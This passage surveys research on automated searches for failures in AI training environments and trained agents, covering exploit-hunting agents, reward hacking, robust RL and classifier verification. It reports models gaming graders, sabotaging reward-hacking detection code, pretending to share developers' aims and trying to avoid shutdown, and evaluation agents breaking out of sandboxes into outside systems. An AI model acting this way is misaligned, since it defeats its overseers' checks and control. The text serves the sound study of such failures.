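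Repairs also need to be checked. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the real fix, usually because of ordinary programming errors. When the procedure didn't filter out such tests, a language model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was. Xiaomi's cleaning is less prone to this problem because it mostly removes leaked answers and restricts access, which doesn't require new tests.

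Repeated attack and repair can still work. Rajan cites a project that lowered the attack success rate of Claude Opus 5 on a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%, though this means about one attack in eight still succeeded.

Flaws that a determined attacker can find may matter little if an agent in normal training never uses them. Rajan examined this using 873 solutions that were in an open coding agent's training data because they had passed their tests. On a case mentioned in the task description, 169 (19%) behaved differently from the correct solution, and a language model classified 60 (7%) as wrong. Two other language-model reviews of the same cases put the share between 6% and 11%. The share was about 5% in a second dataset and about 2% in a third. So wrong solutions did pass the tests in ordinary training data, though much less often than the attacks on SWE-bench might suggest.

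The audit also includes a test similar to the perturbation half of the 2018 proposal, but it targets the grader. Rajan took correct answers to 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows, and checked whether each task's grader still accepted them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers, including one that passed a physical map with every value multiplied by 1.34. An agent told to cheat, with an hour per task, had failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with these graders. Attackers look for an easy way to get the reward, so they can miss a grader that is too tolerant. The damage test finds such graders without a language model, but it must start from a correct answer.

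### Test beds with planted exploits

Researchers can't tell what share of the existing exploits any of these searches found, because nobody knows how many there are. They can instead plant exploits themselves and measure what share of those a search finds.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. They planted four kinds of exploit in it. In single-player games, the agent could find a file with the solution or take advantage of a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. For each exploit the researchers wrote a function

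$$h(\text{observation},\,\text{action}) \in \{0,1\}$$

that returns 1 when the agent uses it. A program can therefore detect every use without a person or a language model having to judge the agent's behaviour.

Twelve language models played the games in series of three, called trajectories, and remembered the earlier games in each series. On average, they used an exploit in 17% of trajectories, with individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. They exploited the planted bugs most often, at 35%, and inserted text into the opponent's instructions least often, at 4%. The figures for individual models are imprecise because each model played only 25 trajectories with a planted bug.

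The models generally cheated more when the games were harder. This is a problem for developers who remove the reward from hacks, as Xiaomi did, because doing so on very hard tasks may leave training with nothing better to reinforce. Forbidding hacks in the instructions reduced cheating but did not end it. In a separate experiment with ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

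Roth and colleagues didn't ask the models to look for exploits, so the hack rate they measured depends on both whether a model can find an exploit and whether it chooses to use it. To measure an attacker's ability to find exploits, a developer would need to tell it to search for them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the two. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and there is also a secure grader that is meant to resist all of them. The difference between the two rewards,

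$$r_{\text{flawed}} - r_{\text{secure}}$$

shows when a solution has earned credit it doesn't deserve. This is the reward-model search from the 2018 proposal with the secure grader as the gold reward. The measure also picks up honest solutions with mistakes that the flawed grader overlooks, and in the early training runs these made up many of the apparent hacks.

The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new ones. Without this instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A developer who tested the models only without the instruction would have concluded that Qwen was much worse at finding exploits, but it was mainly less likely to look for them unless told to.

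Training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, though they found a few types only after training. Even the trained attackers missed about two thirds of the planted exploits, although EleutherAI had put hints in the problem descriptions that made each one possible to work out. A developer would therefore have little reason to trust an environment just because such an attacker found no exploits in it.

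A good score on a test bed is only indirect evidence of how an agent will behave in real environments, because researchers can plant only the kinds of exploit they have thought of. The hack agent was useful to Xiaomi because it found exploits the team had not thought of. In Roth and colleagues' games, an agent that discovered an unplanned flaw would count as honest. EleutherAI's secure grader can detect an unplanned exploit, but only if the exploit doesn't also work on that grader.

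### Instructed and trained attackers

The 2018 proposal was to *train* agents to find failures. Most of these searches use a model that trained for something else.

| Search | Attacker | Trained to find exploits? |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | A dedicated agent with examples of earlier exploits | The report mentions guidance but not training |
| Zarov and colleagues | The model in training | No, it trained for the task reward |
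| Rajan | Claude models with instructions to cheat | No |
| Roth and colleagues | Twelve language models playing games | No, and they had no instructions to cheat |
| EleutherAI | Qwen and GPT-OSS models | Yes, on examples of other exploits |

In 2018, an agent could search for flaws only if somebody trained it to. General-purpose models can now do this from instructions, which takes fewer resources than training. Rajan's results also show how much an attacker can gain from a better underlying model, even without training on exploits.

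Training the attacker by reinforcement learning is difficult here because a grader usually gives either full reward or none, so the attacker gets no credit for coming close. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and trains on groups of 16, about 98% of the groups will contain no success, and a method that compares attempts within a group gets no training signal from them. Each repair makes successes rarer. Adv-RM's attacker was easier to train because the reward models it attacked gave every response a score.

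EleutherAI had similar trouble when it tried to produce hacking in Qwen models with reinforcement learning, before turning to fine-tuning on examples. The models learned to hack very slowly unless they were instructed to. Zarov and colleagues, by contrast, had to keep removing exploits that their model found without being asked. Their run was far larger, and a team of agents with a working computer has more ways to cheat than a model that submits a short program.

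### Does learned hacking spread?

A model that trains on exploits may start to misbehave in ways unrelated to graders. This is the main objection to training attackers, and it applies equally to a policy that learns exploits by accident.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave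 well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found something similar with much milder material. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, has over a thousand examples of a model gaming the stated criteria on small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 gamed other kinds of task as well. It also gave harmful advice, expressed a wish to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because they trained on written examples instead of letting a model discover the hacks through reinforcement learning. The experiment at Anthropic partly addresses this limitation, although its model also had help learning what the hacks were. ARA's attacker showed a smaller effect of the same kind, becoming more sycophantic after training only to cheat on code.

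The reply is that how far cheating spreads into wider misbehaviour depends on what the model takes the cheating to mean. If its instructions imply that it should do the task honestly, a model that learns to cheat is also learning to act against the wishes of the people it works for, whereas a model told that cheating is welcome is learning to follow instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried instructions that allowed cheating during training, including one that asked the model to hack whenever it could because this would help the developers understand their environments. With these instructions, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model hacked more than 99% of the time.

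Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) provides supporting evidence from supervised training. Models picked up less of the bad behaviour as a general habit when the training prompts requested it, and requests that drew out more of the behaviour before training worked better.

This result is encouraging for building an attacker. The developer wants the attacker to find exploits, so the instruction is true and the nearly constant hacking is desirable. That hacking would be a disaster in a product, but nobody needs to release the attacker to the public.

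One reason not to rely on permission alone is that it left 10% to 25% of the measured misbehaviour in place. Another is that the strongest evidence comes from one company's models and environments, and from tests for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers thought to look for. Models may also differ in how much they keep cheating when nobody asks them to. In EleutherAI's experiments, Qwen mostly stopped without a request and GPT-OSS mostly didn't, although EleutherAI did not measure wider misbehaviour.

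The objection is weaker against attackers that only follow instructions, like Rajan's, because searching an environment doesn't change their weights and so can't teach them bad habits. The search may even help prevent bad habits in the model that later trains there, because stopping the model from learning to hack was another remedy that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. This is a good reason to search for exploits before training begins instead of waiting for the policy to find them.

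The Avalon model found many exploits in training. In later tests, it almost always refused to take harmful actions, so there was no sign of the broad misbehaviour that Anthropic observed. However, in two of three scenarios it became less likely to report problems to people outside its team. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

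A hack agent's permission to search also needs limits that the agent can't cross. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. A hack agent's job is to work out how a scorer can go wrong, so its developer should expect it to try to leave the sandbox if the scorer, or information about it, is outside.

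Milder versions of this occurred in the Avalon run. In 25 environments, agents probed the platform that ran them instead of working on the task, but the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining login details. The researchers treat everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. They keep the reference answers and network rules outside it, where the agents can't change them, and add the hidden tests only when a submission is ready for grading.

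## Driving and walking agents: finding rare failures and the disturbances that cause them

While a hack agent looks for flaws in the reward, the second half of the 2018 proposal is about finding failures in the trained agent, which can crash a car even when its reward correctly punishes crashes. In a simulator, this search needs no human judge because the simulator detects crashes. But a well-trained agent rarely fails, so an attacker has few failures to learn from.

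Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this difficulty in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), the paper that Leike and colleagues cited for their proposal.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drove a car around simulated racetracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing, and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The starting conditions varied between episodes. For the car, they were 12 numbers that set the shape of the track, and for the humanoid, a standing pose.

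The usual test draws starting conditions at random and counts the failures. If an agent fails with probability $p$ per episode, the chance that $N$ episodes contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

so a tester needs about $3/p$ episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. Finding that failure at random would take about 330,000 episodes, while the agent's entire training took about 275,000. Uesato and colleagues also imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. By the same rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that its car was worth releasing.

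Random tests are also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in its training. In the random tests, 36 never failed, so those tests could not rank them. An agent that almost never fails gets very little training signal about failures, and reliability rose and fell during training, so picking the last version would not have been safe either.

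### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The remedy is a *failure predictor*, a small network $f$ that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a starting condition $x$:

$$f(x) \approx f_*(x) = \Pr[\text{failure} \mid x]$$

Training the predictor takes many examples of failure, and the finished agent rarely fails, so Uesato and colleagues used records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Each record gave the starting condition, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. The researchers left out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often. The developer already has these records, so training the predictor requires no new episodes.

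They explain why this can work with a simplified case. Write $\theta$ for the version of the agent, and suppose that the failure probability splits into two factors,

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the starting condition and $h$ is the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, each episode teaches the predictor 100 times as much about $g$. It may still be badly wrong about $h$ for the final agent, but that does no harm to the search, since halving every prediction leaves the order of the starting conditions unchanged.

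The search draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs the agent only on the one the predictor rates most dangerous. If the agent doesn't fail, the search draws a fresh set. This saves a great deal of time because a prediction takes far less time than an episode. Drawing a fresh set also keeps the search from endlessly testing one condition whose danger the predictor overestimates.

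| Median cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, episodes | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| With the predictor, episodes | 5 | 33 |
| Random testing, time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| With the predictor, time including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, and none in driving. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on and still fail on similar ones, which the predictor can recognise. Xiaomi's hack agent used old failures in a similar way.

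### From a biased search to a failure rate

A car that crashes on one in five of the most dangerous tracks may be very safe on ordinary ones. *Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method for correcting this bias. The tester draws starting conditions from a density $q$ that favours dangerous ones, and then divides each result by how much $q$ over-represents that condition compared with the ordinary density $p_X$:

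$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if the agent fails from condition $X_t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a poor $q$ makes it vary widely. Uesato and colleagues proved that it varies least when $q$ is proportional to $p_X\sqrt{f_*}$.

To draw from this density, the tester picks an ordinary starting condition and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, repeating until one is kept. The agent runs only from the conditions that the tester keeps. The estimate becomes

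$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(X_t)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary conditions. The tester can compute $Z$ from the predictor without running the agent.

Suppose the car crashes once in 100 attempts on the hardest 1% of tracks and once in a million on the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would expect about one crash and have a 36% chance of seeing none.

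With an accurate predictor, $\sqrt f$ is 0.1 on hard tracks and 0.001 on easy ones, and $Z$ is 0.00199. About half of the test episodes now take place on hard tracks, so 10,000 episodes produce about 50 crashes. Each crash counts as $1/0.1 = 10$, and the estimate is

$$0.00199 \times \frac{50 \times 10}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0001$$

which is the correct rate, now based on 50 crashes instead of one.

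The goal was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of repeated tests. The predictor reduced the number of episodes required from 11,000 to 750 in driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. This reduction is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all the common kinds of failure. The researchers determined the true rates by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones.

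Uesato and colleagues treat the accurate estimates as evidence of good coverage, because the estimates would have varied widely if the predictor had badly underrated an important group of failures. This inference is reasonable for failures that contribute much to the total rate. But a kind of failure that accounts for 1% of crashes could go unnoticed and hardly change the estimate, and even 1% matters if the outcome must never happen.

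### When the predictor misleads

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. If the agent learns a new manoeuvre late in training that causes crashes on a few tracks, the earlier records will contain no such crashes, and the predictor may rate those tracks as safe.

Adding a third kind of track to the example shows the effect. One track in 10,000 has a shape on which the final car always crashes, but the predictor rates it as easy. The true failure rate doubles to about 2 in 10,000. The test would include such a track only about once in 20,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes has a 60% chance of missing it and producing an estimate of half the true rate. If the track does appear, its crash counts as 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. The estimate is still right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will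 probably get a figure that is too low.

Uesato and colleagues offer two safeguards against a bad predictor. The humanoid's predictor compares each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in its records and predicts a failure probability near one half if none is close, so unfamiliar poses get tested more often. A tester can also split the episodes between random testing and the predictor's choices, and use the random result if it contains several failures. This needs at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone, however bad the predictor is.

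The search picks whole tracks and poses from the same distribution as ordinary ones rather than looking for a minimal perturbation, and it doesn't compare a failing track with a similar one that the car completes. Uesato and colleagues deliberately excluded conditions outside the training distribution, partly because other researchers had questioned the practical value of resistance to small pixel changes. A developer could adapt the method by starting from a track that the car completes and looking for the closest set of 12 numbers that makes it crash. The developer would still have to decide how much a sharper bend counts compared with a longer straight.

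### The most probable route to a collision

A starting condition is set only once, but aircraft and cars meet disturbances throughout an episode. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for sequences of disturbances that end in failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS.

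Every collision-avoidance system fails if another pilot behaves badly enough, so finding some failure is easy and not very useful. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most probable one. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation, and $E$ the set of failures. The search solves

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\;\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{\text{end}}\in E$$

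In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they were not following the system's advice. For encounters between two aircraft, their probabilities came from a statistical model of radar records covering the whole US airspace. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The attacker earns $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$ at every step, so its total reward is highest on the most probable path. If the episode ends without a failure, it also loses reward equal to the *miss distance*, the shortest distance between the aircraft. This penalty helps because it distinguishes a near miss from a wide one, whereas the humanoid tests recorded only whether the agent fell.

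The penalty for missing a collision has to outweigh the gain from choosing more probable manoeuvres. Suppose a collision has a total log-probability of −40, while a more ordinary flight with −20 keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart. If the penalty is the distance in feet, the ordinary flight scores −620, which is worse than the collision's −40. If the distance is in miles, the ordinary flight scores −20.1, which is better than the collision's score, so the attacker would learn to avoid collisions.

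Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible choices and runs more simulations down branches that have scored well, while still trying those it has rarely explored. They had ACAS X only as a finished program and couldn't read its internal state, so at each step the search chose a seed for the simulator's random number generator. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

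The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The 18% isn't an estimate of the risk of flying, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, they couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

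In one group of failures, three aircraft all received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it, but here all three got conflicting messages. The developers already knew about this problem, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults. Many two-aircraft failures required behaviour that pilots rarely show, such as a sudden dive towards a passing aircraft. Preventing these would have meant issuing more alerts during ordinary flights.

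The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same random seeds and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. EleutherAI compares a flawed and a secure grader in the same way. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in ordinary simulations, and in September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement for TCAS.

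Later work changed the search method and the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more probable and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) used a reward that depends on a failure's severity as well as its probability, whereas the original reward treats all failures as equally bad.

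### What "most probable" leaves out

The most probable path to failure may not belong to the most probable kind of failure. If one kind can happen in only one way, with probability 1 in a million, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, with probability 1 in 10 million each, the second kind is 100 times as likely. A search for the most probable path would still return the first. Importance sampling accounts for the combined probability of all the paths, so it is better for estimating risk, while stress testing gives engineers a particular sequence they can replay and study.

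The choice of units can also change which of two paths looks more probable when the paths differ in length. The value reported for one two-aircraft collision, $5.3\times10^{-18}$, is a probability density, not a probability, so it depends on the units. If each second has one disturbance, measuring it in tenths of a degree instead of degrees lowers the density by a factor of $10^{36}$ for a 36-second encounter and $10^{48}$ for a 48-second one. Dividing each path's density by that of the most ordinary path of the same length would remove this dependence.

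### Altering what the agent observes

Disturbances can also affect an agent's sensors while leaving the world unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker that alters the observations of simulated walking and running robots. The attacker sees the true state $s_t$ and replaces it with a false one, $\hat s_t$. The robot acts on the false state, but its action takes effect in the true one. The attacker looks for the alterations that solve

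$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat s_{t,i}-s_{t,i}|\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for every step } t \text{ and every reading } i$$

where $r_t$ is the robot's reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the robot's policy stays fixed, it is simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker can then train by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of $-r_t$, and needs no access to the robot's network.

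Zhang and colleagues compared the learned attacker with random noise and with the strongest earlier attack, all under the same limit $\varepsilon$. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Robot | $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
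| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the four-legged Ant's reward by only 7%, but the earlier attack made it stop and the learned attacker made it run the wrong way. A developer who tested the robot only with random sensor noise would have considered it quite robust.

Part of the weakness is in the policy itself, not only in the neural network. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which the agent uses a table of optimal actions and so makes no approximation errors. An attacker that shifts the agent's observed position by one square can still lead it into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers earlier observations and actions almost completely avoids this, because it can infer its true position.

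They therefore gave the robots a memory and trained them in alternation with the attacker. They also penalized large changes in action after small changes in observation. They scored each robot by its lowest reward under six types of attack, which included hundreds of separately trained attackers. Ant's worst result rose from −872 to 3,765 and HalfCheetah's from −660 to 4,806. Without the penalty, Ant's worst result reached only 716. Even with all three measures, attacks removed from 16% of the reward for Walker2d to 46% for Hopper.

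The paper's attacker causes as much damage as it can within a fixed limit, $\varepsilon$, on the disturbance. It doesn't minimise the disturbance, although the paper compares it to a "minimal adversarial example". A developer could estimate the smallest harmful limit by training attackers with smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ until the robot stayed on course. This would require a new attacker for each value and would give only an upper bound on the smallest harmful $\varepsilon$.

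### Three measures of a small disturbance

For a single input, a tester has to choose how to measure the size of one change. A disturbance over time also raises the question of how to combine the changes at different steps. With $\delta_t$ for the change at step $t$, three natural choices are

$$\max_t|\delta_t|,\qquad \#\{t:\delta_t\neq0\},\qquad -\sum_t\log\frac{p(\delta_t)}{p(0)}$$

These are the largest change at any step, the number of steps disturbed, and the total improbability compared with no disturbance. Zhang and colleagues limit the largest change, and Lee and colleagues minimise improbability, though without dividing by $p(0)$. Neither method limits the number of steps disturbed.

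The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose a robot reads one sensor 1,000 times, and the sensor's normal errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Three invented disturbances all make the robot fall:

| Disturbance | Largest change | Steps disturbed | Improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slight shift throughout | **0.01** | 1,000 | 20 |
| A moderate shift for a short time | 0.03 | 50 | **9** |
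| A brief large error | 0.2 | **5** | 40 |

Each disturbance is the smallest by one measure, shown in bold. The right measure depends on what the developer is worried about. A limit on the size of each change suits an attacker who controls the sensor but must avoid setting off an alarm that checks each reading. The number of steps matters if an attacker can send only a few false messages. For accidents, a suitable measure is how improbable the disturbance is, provided that the model of the disturbances is realistic.

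That condition is demanding. Ordinary noise adds an average of 0.5 per step to the improbability, so 1,000 normal readings would score about 500, far more than any disturbance in the table. The slight shift is rare only because all 1,000 errors are identical. This would almost never happen with independent errors, but it is common with a badly calibrated sensor. If calibration errors also have a standard deviation of 0.05, a constant shift of 0.01 has an improbability of only 0.02 instead of 20. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across steps, given the state. A search under that assumption will underestimate how likely lasting faults are unless the simulator includes them in the state.

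A developer can also combine measures. For example, an attacker could pay a fixed price $\kappa$ for every step it disturbs, so that its reward under Zhang and colleagues' scheme becomes

$$-r_t-\kappa\cdot\mathbb{1}[\delta_t\neq0]$$

Raising $\kappa$ would make the attacker save its disturbances for when they do the most damage, such as while the robot has one foot in the air. The limit $\varepsilon$ would still apply, so the developer could plot how many disturbed steps it takes to cause a fall at each size of change.

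### Attackers that read the target's activations

The attacks on the robots and on ACAS X treated the target as a black box. A developer can usually see inside the network, and a *white-box* attacker uses this access. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this access helps in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of 11 players. The attacker played against a fixed target and observed the target's internal activations as well as the game. Some attackers also saw the probabilities of the target's next actions and its estimate of how well it was doing.

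Against 20 targets, attackers that saw the target's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as closed-box attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. Seeing only the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it would do helped less. The tenfold reduction in training matters to a developer who has to repeat the search after each change to an agent.

The gain was smaller for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The attacker altered the model's activations directly to make it write toxic text. White-box attackers learned faster, but by the end of training they did about as well as attackers that saw only the text. Users also can't type an altered activation, so there may be no prompt that causes the same failure.

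The evidence that white-box attackers help to repair an agent is weak. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman tested this in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their paper. They trained robots against attackers that disturbed the robots' actions, then changed the robots' mass and friction. HalfCheetah averaged 1,019 points after training against white-box attackers, 914 after closed-box attackers and 902 with no attacker. For Hopper, the figures were 716, 645 and 673. White-box training had the higher average in all four comparisons, but only its lead over closed-box training on Hopper was statistically significant at the 5% level. The later paper used only HalfCheetah and reported no clear improvement.

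The football attackers didn't have to keep their disturbances small either. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the target fail as adversarial, and note that related work on such policies doesn't require subtlety. They suggest that one could require the attacker to behave much like a harmless player. An agent that loses to a slightly unusual opponent has a more worrying weakness than one that loses only to bizarre play, but the number of goals conceded doesn't distinguish the two.

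## The smallest change that fools an image classifier

The searches on robots, cars and aircraft found disturbances that caused failures, but they couldn't prove that no smaller disturbance would also cause one. Researchers have produced such proofs for small image classifiers. Image classification is a much simpler task because the network sees one picture and gives one label, and people agree on the right answer.

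### One boundary, several distances

Write $h(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to a picture $x$, and $g(x)$ for the label that a person would give. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) specifies, an adversarial example $x'$ must have the same true label as the original $x$. For a classifier, the search for the minimal perturbation therefore becomes

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)=g(x)=g(x')\;\text{ and }\;h(x')\neq g(x')$$

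Only a person can check that $g(x')=g(x)$, so in practice researchers assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation. The distance limit then also replaces the human check, so a computer can run the search without a person.

The distance $\|x'-x\|$ is usually one of four. With $\delta_i$ for the change to pixel $i$, they are

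$$L_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq0\},\qquad L_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

$L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_1$ adds up the changes, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. ($L_0$ is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one.)

A classifier with two inputs shows how much the choice matters. Suppose its score is $3x_1+4x_2$ plus a constant, it changes its label when the score falls to zero, and the score is now 10. A perturbation reaches the boundary if $3\delta_1+4\delta_2=-10$. Three perturbations that do so are:

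| Perturbation | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.43, −1.43) | 2 | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |
| (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | **2** | 1.6 |
| (0, −2.5) | **1** | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The bold figures are the smallest possible under each measure. The $L_\infty$ minimum is $10/(3+4)=10/7$, the $L_2$ minimum is $10/\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=2$, and the smallest change to a single input is $10/4=2.5$. These are three different perturbations, so "the minimal perturbation" is undefined until the developer chooses a norm. The $L_0$ minimum isn't unique, because changing only the first input by −3.33 also works.

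The same formulas show why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Take a linear classifier with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and a score 5 above the boundary. Changing one pixel moves the score by at most 0.1, so an attacker who changes as few pixels as possible needs at least 50. If the attacker can change every pixel, moving each by $5/78.4\approx0.064$ in the harmful direction is enough. With more pixels of the same weight, the necessary change per pixel would be smaller.

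### Upper bounds from attacks and lower bounds from proofs

If an attack finds a misclassified picture at distance 0.05 from the original, the smallest change that fools the network is at most 0.05. The attack may have missed closer pictures, because most attacks follow the network's gradient and can stop at a local minimum. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

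A lower bound requires a proof that no picture within a given distance fools the network. There are far too many pictures to test, so a *verifier* uses the network's structure. Many networks consist of linear steps separated by *ReLUs*, units that compute $\max(0,z)$. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network becomes linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can decide whether any allowed picture gets the wrong label. But $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ possible combinations of positive and negative inputs.

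*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of combinations a verifier has to examine. Its algorithm lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false while it looks for a solution, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough. The team tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for a drone version of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Trying every combination for one network would mean about $2\times10^{90}$ cases. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the networks, with about 1.5 million splits over four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

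The same program can find upper and lower bounds on the smallest change. For one input, Reluplex found a changed advisory within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the smallest change lies between the two. The proof at 0.025 took about ten minutes, longer than any other query for that input. Proofs can get much slower as the distance grows. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

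Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for a large family of problems that have resisted one for decades. The first part is easy, because anyone can run the network on a proposed picture and look at the output. For the second part, they translated logic puzzles into networks. Each variable in the puzzle becomes an input that is 0 for false or 1 for true, and a clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes

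$$y=1-\max\big(0,\;1-(a+b+(1-c))\big)$$

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. Adding up the outputs of all the clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network can reach that total would quickly solve every such puzzle.

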